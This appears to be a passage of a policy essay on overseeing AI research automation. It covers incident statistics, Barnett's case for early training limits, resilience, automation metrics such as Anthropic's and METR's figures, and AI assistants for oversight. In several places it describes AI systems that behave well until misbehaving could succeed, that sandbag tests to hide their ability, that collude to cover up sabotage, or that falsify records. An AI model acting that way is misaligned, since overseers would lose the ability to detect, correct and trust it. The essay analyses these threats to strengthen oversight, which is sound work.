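The rule also works only if somebody notices every incident. If monitors catch only a share d of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). A company can estimate d by planting failures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes one version of this, "oversight red-teaming", in which staff instruct an AI to sabotage research in a realistic copy of the company's systems and count how often the usual safeguards catch it. If the safeguards catch 160 of 200 attempts, d is 80% and the limit rises to 1 in 8,000. But this measures how well the safeguards work against the AI systems the company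 already has. A more capable system could find methods that none of the planted attacks used. The company would then have no usable figure for d, and without one, a clean record gives no limit.

The most serious problem is the rule's assumption that the cases are comparable. This holds for light bulbs because a bulb can't behave differently when it is in the test batch, but a strategic AI could behave well until misbehaving was likely to succeed.

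Suppose a system would act against its developer only when it found a certain opportunity, such as unmonitored access to its own parameters, and that this opportunity comes up in one session in a million. There is a 97% chance that it never comes up in 30,000 sessions, in which case the record would be clean whether or not the system had such a plan. At 10 million sessions a day, it would come up about ten times on the first day of full use.

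More sessions would help if the opportunity kept coming up at the same rate, but not if it arose only after the developer, reassured by the clean record, gave the system more access. This is a reason to collect incident reports now, while AI systems still make mistakes that people can see, and not to treat a later fall in reports as proof of safety. Some of the agents in the July 2026 attack were already falsifying records.

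### Barnett's case for restricting training early

If a dangerous system might show no sign of danger in use, governments could act during training, which still leaves physical evidence. Barnett argues mainly for keeping that option open, because governments that later decide AI has become too dangerous will need to be able to stop its development and check that their rivals have stopped too.

The plan Barnett considers would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. Governments would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes large runs unnecessary. People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

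Barnett wants to act before a dangerous model exists because nobody can prove that every copy of one has been deleted. Training produces many copies of a model, spread over many chips. The parameters of the largest open models take up only about 1 TB, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete every copy it had and still be unable to convince a rival that it had done so. Other governments would then have to monitor chip use as well as model training, down to very small sites.

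Barnett lists 15 developments that could close off the option of restraint, and rates how hard each would be to undo:

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer reasoning at inference; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can survive and spread without human help |
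| Difficult to reverse | Untracked chips; untracked chip factories; training spread over small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; governments' refusal to allow verification; weak enforcement |

Some of these developments make others worse. As algorithms improve, for example, inspectors have to look for smaller groups of chips. Limits on research are easiest to verify while few people can advance the frontier, because inspectors can interview them and would notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. Those interviews would achieve little if AI did the research.

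Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. For the same reason, nobody can be sure that this point hasn't already passed. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or if someone could modify it to do so. On a strict reading, models that already write most of their developers' code might be close to meeting this definition.

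The case for acting early is strongest for measures that are easy to adopt. Barnett recommends locating existing chips, building location tracking into new ones, requiring developers to report their capabilities and incidents, and exchanging information with China. These steps would be useful even if no government ever restricted training. Barnett also suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. That would be harder politically, since many universities and smaller countries want their own chips.

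International inspection would be even harder. Barnett doesn't expect today's leaders to accept intrusive checks, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett also acknowledges that these measures matter less to a government that accepts lower assurance, such as one that relies mainly on legal liability.

### Institutions and resilience

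Barnett's plan requires governments to keep dangerous models from existing or spreading. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and would put more effort into helping society withstand what people do with them.

They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For instance, a new drug has to go through clinical trials however quickly AI discovers it. They criticise AI executives for ignoring such obstacles, and say that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake when they treat slowing AI as the main way to keep people safe.

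Kapoor and colleagues favour using many defences against AI risks and call resilience the most neglected of them. Their position grew out of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

Resilience would make an overseer's job easier because fewer harms would be irreversible. Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's patient records. An incident report the next day comes soon enough if the hospital has offline backups and staff can work on paper for a week, but too late if it has neither. An overseer can also inspect backups and emergency plans without knowing anything about the model, and preparing for an attack doesn't require predicting which system will carry it out.

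But resilience may currently be falling behind. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can guard against the risks. This also supports Barnett's point about dependence, because it is harder to restrain a technology that already helps run the power grid.

The two sides disagree most about what a superhuman system could do. If it had to work through banks, laboratories and government offices that check its requests, strengthening those checks would give people time to notice and respond. If it could deceive the people who run these institutions, or act through thousands of institutions at once, defences designed for human attackers might all fail at once. Neither side can settle this with evidence from today's systems. One argument for Barnett's view is that excessive caution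 can be corrected later, at least in principle, while the release of a dangerous model can't. Kapoor and colleagues' proposals, however, would help even if restraint failed.

*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) brings together defenders of the "normal technology" view and forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. Despite their differences, both groups support developer transparency, independent audits, governments able to track AI progress, and a ban on unmonitored self-improvement. Preventing unmonitored self-improvement requires knowing how much AI research AI systems already do.

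### Measuring how much of the research AI does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics. Several concern what it calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more work to check while leaving fewer people who understand it. It can also narrow the gap if researchers use the time they save to check more, or if AI makes fewer errors than they do.

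Half of the metrics rely mainly on company records or on incidents and faults that somebody has found:

| Metric | Where the figures come from | What could mislead an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of research spending | Accounts and invoices | It also rises when a company buys chips for larger training runs |
| How the company divides its computing power | Data-centre records | The company decides how to classify each job |
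| Number and seniority of researchers | Payroll | Staff numbers change for many reasons |
| How researchers spend their time | Time-tracking software | Time spent on review doesn't prove understanding |
| Faults in AI-generated work, by level of review | Faults that people found later | Undiscovered faults don't count |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Monitoring | A fall may mean that the AI hides better |
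| Actions that AI may take without approval | Permission settings | Staff may approve everything else without looking |

An AI would find it hardest to distort the accounts and the payroll, because suppliers, banks and tax offices hold matching records. Suppose a developer's annual spending on computing power for research rises from $4 billion to $9 billion, while its spending on researchers stays at $1 billion. Computing's share then rises from 80% to 90%. An overseer should then ask whether the extra chips are training larger models or running AI researchers. The share alone doesn't show this, so the metrics work best in combination. The paper suggests that governments start with confidential reports on four of them: computing's share of research spending, how computing power is used, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and attempts at subversion.

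Developers have begun to publish some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August. "Led" means that the AI completed most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised and approved the result. The person can approve the work without understanding it. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, but that this could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

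Outsiders have checked one company's progress in more depth. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data that the company provided from mid-August to late October. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to a summary by Globaia, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. Globaia also reports that AI mostly helped researchers and couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

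METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the change, so an overseer who tracked only the size of Anthropic's training runs would probably have missed it. This is the best reason so far to add measures of automation to compute records.

The evidence was also hard to obtain and share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

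Some metrics are weak evidence no matter who sees them. In February, Anthropic used a survey of its staff to argue that the risks from automated research were low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

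Kapoor and colleagues prefer to give AI agents long, open-ended research projects and have experts judge the results. In their first trials, reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. This is consistent with METR's estimate, which concerns well-specified tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between the two kinds of work. But their method is a test of the model, so although a good paper would prove that an agent can do research, an agent might write a bad one to hide its ability.

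An overseer can't tell from these figures when to step in. Bodkin and colleagues complain that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its metrics would trigger limits. IFP, an American think tank, suggests setting such levels in advance for the research activities that pose severe risks. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications of existing AI.

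A legislature would need reliable figures before it could choose those levels, but Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes public disclosure about AI development as minimal. Amodei wants to begin with transparency laws and add stricter rules once evidence supports them. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this may take too long if powerful AI is only one or two years away, as Amodei estimates. Faster research makes the delay worse, because at twice the old pace an annual report covers what used to be two years of progress.

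### AI assistants for overseers

Overseers could use AI tools to keep up with the AI systems they oversee. These tools can read millions of log entries without fatigue, and people accept continuous monitoring of AI agents that they would not accept for employees. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that automated oversight tools could be cheaper or more effective than human reviewers. Staff at some developers already depend on such tools. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who writes that coworkers now have little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output.

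Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at the task. Bodkin and colleagues find that scalable oversight methods have made progress in limited settings, but they find no documented case of a frontier developer using them in production.

The difficulty is that an overseer who relies on an AI assistant has to know whether to trust it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a piece of AI research contains sabotage. An honest assistant would catch the sabotage 90% of the time and never raises false alarms. If the assistant is certainly honest and finds nothing, the chance of sabotage falls from 10% to about 1.1%:

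(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the assistant would cover up the sabotage, perhaps because it has the same hidden objective as the system it checks. It would then miss sabotage 28% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and a clean report would lower the risk only to about 3%. The overseer could have many copies of the assistant repeat the check. Even if honest copies together never missed sabotage, the risk would stay above 2%, because if one copy would cover it up, all of them would.

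To lower it further, the overseer has to find out whether the assistant is honest, which requires testing the assistant or examining its internal computations. Outside signals were supposed to replace that kind of evidence.

An AI used for oversight may be easier to assess than the system it watches. An overseer could choose an older, weaker model that people have studied for years and that is less able to deceive them, though it may not understand what a superhuman system is doing. A model from another company is less likely to share a hidden objective with the watched system, but it may share some faults because developers use similar data and methods. In a few areas, such as mathematical proofs, a simple program can check the result, so nobody has to trust the AI that produced it, but most safety decisions can't be checked this way.

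Overseers can also use an assistant's discoveries without trusting its judgement. If the assistant reports that someone has altered a log entry, an engineer can compare the entry with a copy on another server. But if it reports that nothing is wrong in a million entries, the engineer can check only a small sample and has to trust the assistant about the rest.
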